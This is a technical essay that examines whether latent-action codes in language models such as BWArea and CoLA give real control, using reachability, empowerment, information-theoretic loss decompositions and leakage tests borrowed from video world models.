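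Bhargava and colleagues placed prompts of up to ten tokens before passages from Wikipedia and used optimisation algorithms to search for a prompt that made a chosen token the most likely continuation. Across Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. When they chose targets evenly from the most to the least likely tokens, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

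These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. The random draws in *GenCtrl* can also miss reachable outputs, especially rare ones. If one input in a million produces a certain output, that output is reachable in the ordinary sense, but 180 random samples will almost certainly miss it. This matters for latent actions because the number of possible code sequences is enormous. Searching over these sequences shows more of what a skilled user could get than sampling them at random, which shows what a careless user would get.

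Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. If the existing text moves the layer's output more than a threshold distance from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The threshold rises in proportion to k.

The account has two gaps for our purposes. The experiments covered one output token at a time and did not test whether the model would then write anything sensible. The search also found a separate prompt for each passage and target, so knowing the right prompt for one passage might not help a user with the next. *GenCtrl*'s definition of controllability has the same gap, because it requires each context to have an input that works but allows that input to differ between contexts.

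Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial case in which the input already contains the desired output. Latent actions need a similar exclusion, because a model with one code for every token would be perfectly controllable by the formal definition, but choosing the codes would amount to typing the text oneself.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that counts how much influence an agent has, without reference to any particular target. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to what it later observes. In Shannon's theory, a channel's capacity is the most information that it can carry. For codes A and outputs Y from a context x, it is

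E(x) = max over p(a) of I(A; Y | x),

where I is the mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing codes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two extremes. If the actions do nothing, empowerment is zero bits, and if they give perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes, it is log₂ N bits. A later introduction to the subject, also titled *Empowerment* (2013), stresses that the measure concerns potential influence. An agent can have high empowerment without ever using it.

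In the earlier example, the sentence "The soup was too" had three codes. With greedy generation they lead to "hot", "salty" and "cold", so empowerment over the next token is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the world model instead samples the token from its distribution, "thin" also becomes possible, with a probability of 30% under codes 2 and 3. But the person choosing the codes has less control over the output, because each code now leaves it partly to chance, and empowerment falls to about 0.96 bits.

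Over several steps, the limit is the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states this limit for a person who can observe the state before each action, as someone picking codes can read the text so far. With 64 codes, the limit is 6 bits per token.

Empowerment is useful for detecting codes that have no effect or that duplicate each other, and it does not require choosing a property to score, such as formality. However, it does not measure whether the codes' effects are useful. If 64 codes selected 64 different misspellings of one word, empowerment over the next token would be the full 6 bits, the same as if they selected 64 quite different ideas.

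None of these measures of possibility depends on how the codes are numbered. If someone renumbered the 64 codes separately for every context, code 12 might produce a polite phrase in one sentence and a semicolon in the next. The reachable sets, the controllable set and the empowerment would all stay the same, but the model would be useless to a person trying to use the codes.

*GenCtrl*'s calibration measures would normally catch such a problem, but they rely on inputs that contain a request, such as "25% formal", and a latent action such as "code 12" doesn't contain one. Measuring the calibration of latent actions therefore requires a rule that translates requests into codes, and the result will depend on that rule as well as on the model.

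### What 64 codes can reach

Under greedy generation, CoLA's 64 codes can produce at most 64 different next tokens from a given context. A lemma in *GenCtrl* generalizes this bound to T steps, after which a deterministic model with vocabulary V and inputs U can produce at most min(|V|ᵀ, |U|ᵀ) different outputs from one starting context. For CoLA this is 64ᵀ.

A codebook of 64 actions allows 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, sequences over ten tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows far more, about 10⁵¹ sequences of the same length. Most of those are gibberish, though, and a codebook that left out only gibberish would lose nothing of value.

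Whether the limit matters depends on the target. A vast number of texts would count as a polite reply, and the model needs to reach only one of them. Even a missing word may not matter much. A model that can't continue "The soup was too" with "thin" might still produce "watery", or express the idea in the next sentence.

A limit on which tokens can be reached at each step matters much more when the target is exact, such as a quotation, a telephone number, a rare surname or a line of computer code. If the required token has a 99% chance of being reachable at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of being able to produce a particular 100-token passage is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The limit also matters for very short answers. If a question calls for a single letter or number and no code leads to the right one, no later tokens can make up for it.

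Training the policy can't remove this limit. Fine-tuning the world model can change which 64 tokens are available, but not how many. If the world model samples its tokens instead, any token in the vocabulary may appear, but the chooser still has only 64 distributions to pick from at each step. In the soup example, the highest chance anyone could get of "thin" is 30%, by picking code 2 or 3.

The actual number can also be lower than the limit of 64ᵀ, because different codes can produce the same token. Jia and colleagues don't report how many different tokens CoLA's 64 codes produce in a typical context.

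### A person or an optimiser

Under the formal definitions, a system is controllable if suitable inputs exist, regardless of who or what finds them. Cheng and colleagues leave controller design out of their study. For latent actions, the controller could be a person who picks codes directly, as a player of Genie picks one of eight buttons. It could also be an optimiser, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which might adjust the policy until the policy picks codes that earn a high reward.

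A person needs to know roughly what a code will do before choosing it. They can learn this by trial and error, but only if what they learn in one context carries over to others. Picking a code for every token would be nearly as much work as writing the text by hand, so direct control is practical only if a simple rule works, such as using code 12 more often to make the text more formal.

An optimiser can use codes that make sense to no one. It can try thousands of responses and reinforce whatever scores well. Because the policy reads the context before each choice, it can learn to use the same code differently in different contexts. Even with the reshuffled codes, a policy could in principle learn which code to choose in each context, but it would learn very slowly because nothing would carry over from one context to another.

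The BWArea and CoLA papers mostly use "controllability" to mean control by an optimiser. In the BWArea paper, Jia and colleagues introduce the problem with examples that suggest control by a person, such as making a model follow specific content guidelines. But the abstract attributes the improved controllability to "fine-tuning the cognitive policy with downstream reward metrics", and the main experiments train that policy on games and reasoning puzzles. The paper also briefly tests whether different codes lead to different sentences, but the codes are random, so nobody chooses one to get a particular result.

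In the CoLA paper, Jia and colleagues likewise expect training the policy on a reward to produce a "more flexible and controllable language adaptation process". They count their mathematics results as better controllability, but the trained policy picks the codes in those results. Their tree search comes closer to choosing codes directly, because it tries different ones during generation without changing the weights. A program still makes the choice, guided by a reward model that scores the results.

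Both the CoLA paper and its multimodal successor, *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, cite Genie for the claim that latent actions improve controllability. In Genie, a person operates the controls and can see that each button has a consistent effect. Neither paper shows the equivalent for text, so the citation supports a kind of control that they do not test.

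A developer who writes a reward and gets the intended behaviour has controlled the model, if indirectly, through an optimiser. But token-level RL already offers this, so the case for latent actions must be that they make training less compute-intensive, more effective or less damaging than token-level RL does. Each new goal also requires a new reward and usually another round of training. If the codes had stable meanings, a person could change the goal from one response to the next.

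The two kinds of control also need different evidence. If an optimiser obtains a high reward, the policy can reach high-reward outputs from the contexts tested, but a person might not have been able to choose the codes by hand. If the optimiser fails, the target may be unreachable, or the algorithm may not have found codes that reach it.

Some uses require avoiding certain outputs rather than reaching a particular one. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, for example, uses control theory to steer a model's activations away from regions associated with toxic or negative meanings, and guarantees with a certain probability that they avoid those regions. For latent actions, the chooser would have to keep to harmless sequences of codes in every response, so it would not be enough for one such sequence to exist.

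### Five requirements

No single paper gives a standard that covers all of this. The requirements below combine the accounts above and add selectivity, which comes from work on steering methods. The field has not adopted them as a set.

| Requirement | Question to ask of the codes | For a person | For an optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Does changing the code change the distribution of outputs? | Essential | Essential |
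| Reach | Can some sequence of codes produce the target from most contexts? | Essential | Essential |
| Consistency | Does a code have the same kind of effect in different contexts? | Essential | Helpful, because learning carries over |
| Calibration | Does a request for a certain value produce that value? | Essential when the amount matters | Depends on the reward |
| Selectivity | Do other properties and abilities stay as they were? | Essential | Essential, and the reward may not cover it |

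Responsiveness is the easiest property to show and the least informative. The heater in the warm room responds to every turn of its dial but still can't reach 16 °C. A claim about reach has to specify its targets and contexts. The α-controllable set is a good way to do this, provided that the test reports the share of contexts in which the model reaches each target.

The formal definition of reach allows a different code sequence to be chosen for every context, whereas consistency requires one code, or one rule for choosing codes, to be fixed first and then work across many contexts. Its effect doesn't have to be identical in each context. A code that makes a contract slightly more formal and a text message much more formal is consistent in direction, though a person who wanted a precise level of formality would also need calibration.

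The average gap between request and result is a reasonable measure of calibration, but it needs a comparison with chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, random choice gives an average gap of 0.33, so a gap of 0.25 is only 0.08 better than chance.

Selectivity is the easiest requirement to neglect, because testing it means measuring something other than the target. In another of *GenCtrl*'s sample dialogues, Qwen3-4B was asked for a story with a formality of 96.31% and wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." This is not a story, but the scorer gave it a formality of 99.64%, well within the tolerance of 0.1.

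## Why is a predictable next token not the same as control?

None of these five requirements concerns how easy the next token is to predict, yet both papers offer easier prediction as evidence for their codes. The BWArea paper reports that its world model's predictions have an average entropy of 0.32 when the model receives a code, compared with 2.11 for a TinyLlama trained on the same amount of text. The CoLA paper reports a prediction loss of 0.45 for its world model and 1.77 for the original Llama 3.1 on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, and concludes that accurate latent actions reduce uncertainty about the next token.

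A loss of 1.77 nats means that Llama gave the correct token a typical probability (geometric mean) of 17%, and a loss of 0.45 nats means 64%. That is a large improvement, but the "accurate" codes here are hindsight actions, which depend on the correct token. The BWArea paper doesn't specify where the codes in its test came from, but they were presumably hindsight actions too.

CoLA's figure is the stronger evidence. Entropy measures how concentrated a model's predictions are, whether or not they are right. A model that always gave 99% probability to the wrong token would have very low entropy and very high loss.

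### Why the evidence counts for something

If the next token has the same distribution whichever code the world model receives, nobody can control the model by choosing codes. The large drops in both papers are good evidence that their codes do carry information about the next token.

Control theory has a similar measure. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the degree of control as the mutual information between the controller's input and the system's next state, given its present state. With c for the context, A for the code and X for the next token, this becomes

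I(X; A | c) = H(X | c) − H(X | c, A).

They call the last term the control loss because it is the variation in the outcome that remains after the controller picks its input. The BWArea paper uses the same formula without the context.

But Touchette and Lloyd also prove that a system is perfectly controllable from a given state only if the control loss is zero and every target is reachable. Low next-token entropy given the code partly meets the first condition but is irrelevant to the second.

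The order of events also differs. In their model, the controller picks an input and the next state follows, so the formula measures influence. A hindsight action is a code assigned after the token, so it only describes the token.

### Where the uncertainty goes

There are two ways to add up the uncertainty about a token and its code taken together. One can start with the token or with the code:

H(X, A | c) = H(X | c) + H(A | c, X)

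H(X, A | c) = H(A | c) + H(X | c, A).

If the context and the token determine the code, then H(A | c, X) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

H(X | c) = H(A | c) + H(X | c, A).

The left side is an ordinary language model's uncertainty. The first term on the right is the policy's uncertainty about which code comes next, and the second is the uncertainty that remains for the world model. Adding codes therefore moves uncertainty from the world model to the policy without reducing the total.

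For example, let "hot", "salty", "cold" and "thin" be equally likely after "The soup was too", which makes 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Number of codes | Tokens per code | Policy's uncertainty (bits) | World model's uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | four | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | two and two | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | one and three | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| 4 | one each | 2 | 0 |

With four codes, the world model predicts the next token perfectly, but only because the policy now has to choose that token, as the language model did before.

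Touchette and Lloyd give a similar warning about stabilising a system, which means confining it to a small set of states. A system is not necessarily more stable just because the controller's state reveals the system's state exactly. The controller must also reduce the system's own entropy. For text, this means changing how the codes are chosen. A policy that imitates the hindsight actions picks codes that vary about as much as the codes for real text, so its text is about as unpredictable as before.

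Llama's loss was 1.77 nats, or 2.55 bits per token. In CoLA, the codes reduced this by 1.32 nats, or about 1.9 bits, which is about three quarters of the total. The world model's remaining loss is equivalent to a choice among 1.6 equally likely tokens, compared with 5.9 for Llama. The codebook could carry up to 6 bits, so the codes seem to use less than a third of their capacity, but the loss could not have fallen by more than 2.55 bits.

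This suggests that picking a code in CoLA is close to picking the token. This is possible with only 64 codes for 128,000 tokens because the world model also receives the context, so the code only has to separate the few tokens that are likely there. The same calculation for BWArea gives a drop of 1.79 nats, or 85% of TinyLlama's entropy. Both designs are meant to divide the work of predicting the next token between two networks, so the drop is not a flaw in itself. It measures how much of that work the policy does.

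The policy's share is probably somewhat larger than 1.32 nats. CoLA adds random noise when it assigns codes in training, so the same token in the same context can receive different codes. H(A | c, X) is then above zero, and the policy has to predict codes that are partly random. The CoLA paper does not report the policy's prediction loss, which would show whether the share is larger.

### Two different models

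The calculation above treats 1.77 and 0.45 as measurements of one system with and without codes, but they come from different models. A model's prediction loss is the true uncertainty plus a penalty for the model's errors (the divergence between the true distribution and the model's). The difference between two losses is therefore

1.32 = I(X; A | c) + (Llama's errors − CoLA's errors).

CoLA's merge module trained on 200 billion tokens from the same collections as the test passages, and Llama had no such extra training. So part of the improvement may just come from the world model being better adapted to this kind of text.

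A fairer comparison would be a copy of CoLA with a single code, trained on the same text. Jia and colleagues trained two models that come close to this, one by training Llama further on up to 5 billion tokens of the same data and the other by adding eight transformer blocks to Llama. But they reported only how varied the models' text was and their scores on a test of general knowledge, not their prediction losses. BWArea's comparison is closer in the amount of training data, because TinyLlama trained on the same number of tokens, but its use of entropy is a weakness.

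### What a meaningless code would achieve

To judge how impressive it is that 64 codes can remove three quarters of the uncertainty, we can compare them with codes that have no meaning. Every token in a vocabulary has a number, so we can use the remainder when that number is divided by 64 as the token's code. This sorts Llama's vocabulary into 64 groups of about 2,000 tokens each, and the tokens in a group have little connection in meaning.

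If four tokens are again equally likely and their numbers are effectively random, the chance that a given token shares its remainder with none of the other three is (63/64)³, or about 95%. Knowing the remainder leaves, on average, only 0.05 bits of the original 2, so the meaningless code has removed 98% of the uncertainty.

Real text would be harder, because some contexts allow hundreds of plausible tokens and some of these would share a group. Even so, arbitrary groups might well account for most of CoLA's drop in loss. One could easily check this without any training by dividing Llama's probability for the correct token at each position by the total probability of all tokens in its group, then taking the negative logarithm. Neither paper reports this baseline. If it came out near 0.45, the low loss would be no evidence that the learned codes had captured anything about language.

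A user could steer with this code to some extent, because each remainder would restrict the model to a different set of tokens and the model could write the most likely token in that set. But the effect of a given remainder would vary from one sentence to the next, so the code would fail the consistency requirement. Jia and colleagues have other evidence that some of CoLA's codes group related words, but the prediction loss can't distinguish such codes from remainders.

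### Predictable without control, and control without predictability

A model that ignores its code and writes "the" every time has zero entropy given the code, lower than BWArea's or CoLA's, but nobody can make it write anything else. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the control loss is zero but only one target is reachable. The model's entropy is also zero without the code, so measuring the drop in entropy would reveal the problem because the drop is zero, whereas a low entropy figure on its own, such as 0.32, would not.

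*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) presents a language model with hidden random variables and explains their purpose with two examples. The first is a film review generator that could set at the start whether a review will be positive or negative. The second is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every symbol copies the result of a single coin toss, except that each has a small, independent chance of being flipped.

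Suppose each symbol has a 10% chance of being flipped and the sequence is 100 symbols long. If someone sets the coin to 1, about 90 of the symbols will be ones, and if they set it to 0, about 10 will be. They can't determine any single symbol for certain, but they have almost complete control over the mix of ones and zeros.

The coin carries only 1 bit, so it can reduce the uncertainty in predicting 100 symbols by at most 0.01 bits per symbol. Nearly all of that reduction comes at the start, because an ordinary model can infer the coin from the context after a few symbols. Even when the coin is known exactly, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per symbol remain. A separate code for each symbol could reduce this to zero and would score far better on the measure the CoLA paper uses.

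Prediction loss favours codes that settle the details of each token, while the properties people want to control tend to be few and to last for many tokens. For example, a person who wants a positive review would rather have a code that sets the sentiment of the whole review than one that determines the next word. CoLA's inverse dynamics model receives only one future token at a time, which pushes its codes further towards token-level detail.

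### Setting the code by hand

CoLA's result is more than a correlation, because the code is an input to the world model. If we keep the context fixed and replace code 1 with code 2, the replacement causes any change in the next-token distribution.

In an ideal case, the hindsight figure would be the right measure of that effect. If the policy and the world model had both learned their training data perfectly, drawing codes from the policy and tokens from the world model would produce the same combinations of context, code and token as labelling real text does. The mutual information would also be the same, even though the code would now be chosen before the token. Problems arise outside this case, and anyone who wants to control the model must depart from it.

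Many combinations of context and code hardly occur in training. An uncertainty of 1.32 nats is equivalent to a choice among 3.7 equally likely codes, so by this rough average, most of the 64 codes are rare or absent in a typical context. If the inverse dynamics model never assigned code 40 to anything that could follow "The soup was too", the world model was never trained on that combination, and its output may or may not be sensible. The loss of 0.45 doesn't measure this, because it covers only combinations that the inverse dynamics model produced.

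Because of noise in training, CoLA's world model sometimes receives codes that are unlikely for the context. Each one is still paired with the token that actually came next, so the model learns from these cases to output that token regardless of the code. A person trying out codes by hand would often pick unlikely ones, and so would an RL algorithm that moved the policy far from its starting point.

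The loss also measures only one token at a time. In the test, every prediction started from real text, so a bad prediction had no effect on later ones. At 1.9 bits per token, whoever picks the codes for a 500-token response must supply about 950 bits of information. Deciding that the answer should be polite provides perhaps one or two of those bits. Something still has to turn that decision into 500 suitable codes, and the loss doesn't measure how hard this would be.

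### Choosing before the token exists

The remaining problem is that the policy has to choose without the token that made hindsight actions so informative. The appendix to the BWArea paper contains a direct test of this. Jia and colleagues had the policy pick its most likely code at each position of held-out text, gave that code to the world model, and measured the loss on the token that really came next. It was 6.2. When they instead averaged the world model's predictions over all the codes, weighted by the policy's probabilities, the loss was 3.3. (The second figure corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, close to the 27.93 that the paper reports elsewhere, which confirms that the unit is nats.)

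The example of four equally likely tokens can show how one model produces such different figures. Suppose two codes each cover two of the tokens. Under either code, the world model gives 49% to each of that code's tokens and 1% to each of the others.

| How the code is chosen | Probability of the correct token | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| In hindsight | 49% | 0.71 |
| Average over both codes | 25% | 1.39 |
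| One code, picked in advance | 49% or 1%, equally often | 2.66 |

The policy can't predict which pair the next token belongs to. If it commits to one code, that code is wrong half the time, and the world model then assigns high probability to the wrong pair. Codes that divide the tokens more sharply lower the first figure and raise the last.

Jia and colleagues take the gap between 6.2 and 3.3 as evidence that the actions guide the model's output. They are right, because the two losses would be equal if the codes had no effect. But the same numbers show that the near-certainty of the 0.32 figure does not help BWArea predict the text once the policy has to choose the code in advance.

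The model can write well even with a loss of 6.2. If the original text has "hot" and the policy's code leads to "salty", the loss is high but the sentence is fine. The averaged loss of 3.3 is more worrying because it measures how well BWArea as a whole predicts text, and it is well above TinyLlama's entropy of 2.11. The paper does not give TinyLlama's loss, but for a model whose probabilities are reliable, the loss is about equal to the entropy. If that holds here, splitting the model into parts has increased the total uncertainty as well as moving it.

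### Charging for the information in the code

Fleuret deals with this problem in the training objective. In the Free Transformer, each position has a hidden variable with 65,536 possible values. During training, an encoder infers these values from the entire text, and during generation the model draws them at random. Fleuret points out that the encoder could copy the whole text into the hidden variables. The model would then score perfectly in training but be useless for generation, which runs without the encoder.

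The training loss therefore has two parts, the usual prediction loss and a charge for the information that the hidden variables carry. For T positions, the charge is

(1/T) Σₜ max(0, KL(Q(Zₜ | S) ‖ P(Zₜ)) − κ).

S is the text, Q is the encoder's distribution over values of the hidden variable Zₜ, and P is the distribution from which the program draws these values during generation. The hidden variables can carry information up to the threshold κ without penalty. Beyond that, each nat moved into them adds a penalty equal to the reduction in prediction loss.

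Fleuret tested several allowances on artificial sequences. Each sequence was a line of 64 underscores with one letter repeated eight times somewhere in it and random exclamation marks added as noise. A prompt specified the letter. With an allowance of 1/64 of a bit per token, the model made no real use of the hidden variables and behaved like an ordinary model. With a larger allowance, the hidden variables encoded the position of the letters, as one would hope. With a still larger one, they encoded the noise too. At the largest allowance, they encoded the whole sequence, and the model generated faulty sequences.

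CoLA has no such penalty, so nothing in its first training stage penalizes putting information into the code that the world model could have inferred without it. The main limit on that information is the size of the codebook, which allows 6 bits, more than double the average uncertainty of the text. CoLA is less exposed to this problem than the Free Transformer in one way, because its codes come from a policy that has learned which ones suit the context, while the Free Transformer draws them without regard to context.

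### Lower training loss and worse answers

This seems to have gone wrong in one of CoLA's own experiments. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on NuminaMath, a collection of math problems with solutions, using both FTA-I and FTA-P. They then tested the resulting models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, along with a version of Llama given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

| Method | Source of codes in fine-tuning | MATH-500 score |
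|---|---|---|
| FTA-I | inverse dynamics model | 25.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 36.0 |
| FTA-P | policy | 41.0 |

FTA-I reached a much lower training loss on narrow data of this kind, although the paper does not give the figures. But it solved the fewest problems of the three models, scoring 16 points below FTA-P and 11 below ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no codes. With 500 problems, chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large. It could more easily explain FTA-P's 5-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning.

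A simple example shows the overfitting that Jia and colleagues suspected. Suppose a solution ends with "x = 7". The hindsight action for the last token can indicate that a 7 is coming, or at least narrow it down to a few digits. The world model can then learn to take the digit from the action, so training does less to teach it how to solve the equation. On a new problem, the policy would have to solve the equation to supply that action.

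The experiment tested whether a low loss with hindsight actions carries over to a model that has to work without them, and here it did not. However, the poor score may be due to unrelated trouble in FTA-I's extra round of policy training, and the problem may be limited to narrow data. A mathematics score also doesn't measure controllability.

FTA-P also counts against the idea that easier prediction means better control. It is the most successful variant in this comparison, but its codes add no information about the next token beyond what the context already provides, so it lacks the advantage that the 0.45 figure measures.

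### The divergence of 0.09

The divergence between CoLA's predictions, averaged over the codes, and the original Llama's is 0.09. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that the codes may split Llama's distribution into parts.

If Llama's probabilities were exactly right, a model that diverged from them by 0.09 nats would have a loss of about 1.86, slightly worse than Llama's 1.77. (The paper does not specify the direction of the divergence, but this usually matters little for such a small value.) So without hindsight, CoLA is about as uncertain as the model it started from. The small divergence also makes it less likely that extra training explains much of the drop to 0.45, because a world model that had adapted much to the new text should have diverged more from Llama.

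The divergence is not evidence of control, because very different sets of codes can have the same average. If all 64 codes did nothing, the world model would make Llama's own predictions under each of them, and the divergence would be zero. It would also be zero if the codes were the remainders after division by 64 and the policy gave each remainder the right probability. CoLA's loss of 0.45 makes it very unlikely that its codes do nothing, but neither the loss nor the divergence can rule out codes that are as arbitrary as remainders.

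## Do different actions produce different text, and is that control?

The most direct way to find out what a code does is to change it and read what the model writes. Both papers do this and find that changing the code changes the text, which mostly stays readable. But the codes were random, so neither paper tested whether they could be used to get a particular output.

### Random codes after "I like"

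In the BWArea paper, Jia and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I like". For each new token, they drew a random code and took the most likely token under that code. Of the five results they printed, one praises the interior of a car, another is about working with many different people, and a third reads "I like them, especially with the cats."

The prompt and weights were the same each time, and tokens were chosen deterministically, so only the codes can have caused the differences. This is good evidence of responsiveness, at least for this prompt. Unlike a hindsight action, each code came before the token.

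Jia and colleagues also note that the sentences are coherent, and conclude that the action space has more meaningful structure than the raw vocabulary. That comparison is easy to pass, since tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 produce gibberish. At least one of the five sentences is also malformed, beginning "I like my food best) and sometimes love", with an unmatched closing bracket.

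Still, if the test drew its codes evenly, the fluency of the five sentences is some evidence that BWArea's codes are not as arbitrary as the remainders after dividing each token's number by 64. One of the sentences contains "I'm a big fan", which most writers would follow with "of", but a random remainder would allow "of" only one time in 64. Most sentences contain several such points, so random remainders would rarely produce a fluent one. For evenly drawn codes to produce fluent sentences, most of the codes must often lead to the same token when only one makes sense. The codes then have the least effect where the context is most restrictive, which helps fluency but limits control. Five sentences from one prompt are too few to tell how often this happens.

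### Measuring variety

The CoLA paper tests variety on a larger scale. Jia and colleagues took a set of text openings, generated several continuations of each, and converted every text into a list of numbers with BGE-M3, a network that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The diversity score is the reciprocal of the average similarity between continuations of the same opening:

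diversity = 1 / mean of Sim(xⁱ, xʲ), over all pairs with i ≠ j.

An average similarity of 0.7 gives a diversity of 1.43, and 0.6 gives 1.67. The texts in the formula include the opening as well as the continuation, so every pair shares some text and the score depends partly on how long the opening is.

Jia and colleagues compared three ways of generating text: random codes with the most likely token chosen at each step, ordinary sampling from Llama, and tokens drawn at random. They report that the random codes gave more diverse text than Llama did, and that diversity rose as training went from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. The values appear only as lines on a graph whose axis runs from 1.3 to 1.9, which corresponds to average similarities between 0.77 and 0.53.

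The comparison with Llama does not match the amount of randomness. Judging by its loss, ordinary sampling from Llama introduces roughly 2.5 bits of randomness per token. Choosing uniformly among 64 codes introduces 6 bits, although some of that is lost when several codes lead to the same token. The extra randomness should produce more variety. A fairer baseline would raise Llama's temperature, a setting that makes its probabilities more even, until its text was no better than CoLA's, then compare their diversity scores.

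The paper scores text quality with QuRater, a model built to select good training data for language models. This is sensible because broken text can also be varied. But neither score can measure whether a code has the same effect across contexts, because renumbering the codes separately for each context would not change the distribution of texts produced by choosing codes uniformly at random.

Jia and colleagues value diversity because it affects how far RL can improve a model. An RL algorithm can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so even random variety is useful. But a person who wants a formal letter gains little from a model that writes many different letters, unless they know which codes lead to the formal ones. The abstract describes the result as greater diversity than "RL with token-level actions", but the diversity test did not involve RL.

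### Words that go with a code

CoLA's word clouds, which show more frequent words in larger type, come closer to testing consistency. Jia and colleagues made them for individual codes, and some of the codes group related words, which arbitrary remainders would not do.

A word cloud combines many contexts, however. If "please" and "kindly" dominate the cloud for code 12, the code might make any text more polite, or it might just be common in business letters, where most codes would lead to such words. Telling these apart requires comparing code 12 with other codes in the same context, then repeating the comparison in many contexts, including some that are not polite to begin with. The cloud also doesn't show how often the code has its apparent effect, so a consistency test is still needed.

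### Swapping the action in a video model

Researchers who work on video have developed better tests. One of them, which Bruce and colleagues introduced with Genie, measures how much worse a prediction becomes when a random action replaces the inferred one. It uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely one image matches another:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE).

MSE is the mean squared error over the pixels and MAX is the largest value a pixel can have. The unit is the decibel (dB), and 10 dB more means a tenth of the error. The test score is

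ΔPSNR = PSNR with the inferred action − PSNR with a random action,

where both terms compare the model's prediction with the frame that really came next. If the model ignores its actions, the score is zero. A score of 9 dB means that the error is about eight times as large with a random action.

This measure is more demanding than a diversity score because the inferred action has to produce a particular frame, not just a different one. But the action is inferred after seeing the next frame, so a code that contained a copy of that frame would get an excellent score.

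### Moving an action to another scene

To detect such copying, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, added a second score, which they call leakage. They used games that record the player's true actions, and collected groups of eight transitions with the same action, for example eight moments when the player moved left. They inferred a code from each transition and applied it to the starting frames of the other seven. If M(j, k) is the prediction error when the code from scene j is used in scene k, the leakage for that pair is

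D(j, k) = (M(j, k) − M(j, j)) / (M(j, k) + M(j, j)).

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A code that contains only "move left" works equally well in both scenes, so its leakage is 0. If the code instead contains the next frame of its original scene, it predicts almost perfectly there but is useless in the other scene, so its leakage is close to 1. A leakage of 0.5 means the error is three times as large in the other scene as in the original.

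Ayalew and colleagues averaged the score over 200 groups for each game. They compared their method, CLAW, with three earlier ones: Schmidt and Jiang's LAPO, and AdaWorld and CoMo, which both use continuous codes. They also tested CLAW without its penalty on copying. Crafter is a survival game seen from above, and Climber and Ninja are platform games.

| Method | Crafter: ΔPSNR | Crafter: leakage | Climber: ΔPSNR | Climber: leakage | Ninja: ΔPSNR | Ninja: leakage |
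|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 9.14 | 0.42 | 4.90 | 0.68 | 5.27 | 0.35 |
| AdaWorld | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.86 | 0.17 | 2.56 | 0.23 |
| CoMo | 7.43 | 0.44 | 5.59 | 0.80 | 7.32 | 0.86 |
| CLAW without penalty | 2.47 | 0.05 | 4.30 | 0.42 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| CLAW | 8.31 | 0.28 | 5.83 | 0.51 | 9.02 | 0.17 |

The two scores separate two kinds of failure. In Ninja, CoMo's actions have a strong effect, but they work mainly in the scene they were inferred from. Its leakage of 0.86 corresponds to an error about 13 times as large in a new scene. In Crafter, AdaWorld's leakage is almost zero, but only because the model mostly ignores its actions: it predicts the next frame nearly as well from a random action as from the inferred one.

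CLAW has the best balance overall. Ayalew and colleagues say that it avoids both failures, but this overstates the result for Climber, where a leakage of 0.51 means that moving a code to another scene roughly triples the error.

In another test, a program received an image of a target result, searched for a sequence of codes that the world model predicted would lead to it, translated the codes into real moves using a few labelled recordings, and played those moves in the game. In Crafter, the program reached the target in 68% of attempts with CLAW, compared with 27% for CLAW without the penalty. The tests on text don't set a target in advance or check whether the model reached it.

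The planning results also give a reason not to rely on the two scores alone. AdaWorld's world model hardly responded to its codes in Crafter, yet planning with it succeeded 53% of the time, about twice as often as with CLAW without the penalty, which responded more. Perhaps most of the pixel error comes from parts of the image that don't matter for reaching the goal.

A model can also produce an action's intended effect by changing something it was not asked to change, and this might not affect either score. In one Crafter example, Ayalew and colleagues applied a code for moving up when the tile above the player was water. The real game would have blocked the move, but the world model replaced the water with sand and put the player on it. A language model might similarly change the facts of a story to suit a cheerful code.

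### Why codes absorb changes that nobody controls

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, explain leakage with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It describes each frame as a list of numbers, and the next frame is

o′ = o + q + ε,

where o is the current frame, q is the change that the action causes and ε is every other change, such as people walking past. The code is z = Co + Do′ and the prediction is Ao + Bz, where A, B, C and D are learned matrices. If q and ε are unrelated to the current frame, the prediction error comes down to

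E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖².

I is the identity matrix, so the error measures the part of the change that BD does not reproduce. The code contains far fewer numbers than the frame, so BD can't reproduce the whole change. The error is smallest when BD keeps the directions in which q + ε varies most. This is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of summarising data. The formula contains only the sum of q and ε, so training does not favour changes that come from the action over other changes.

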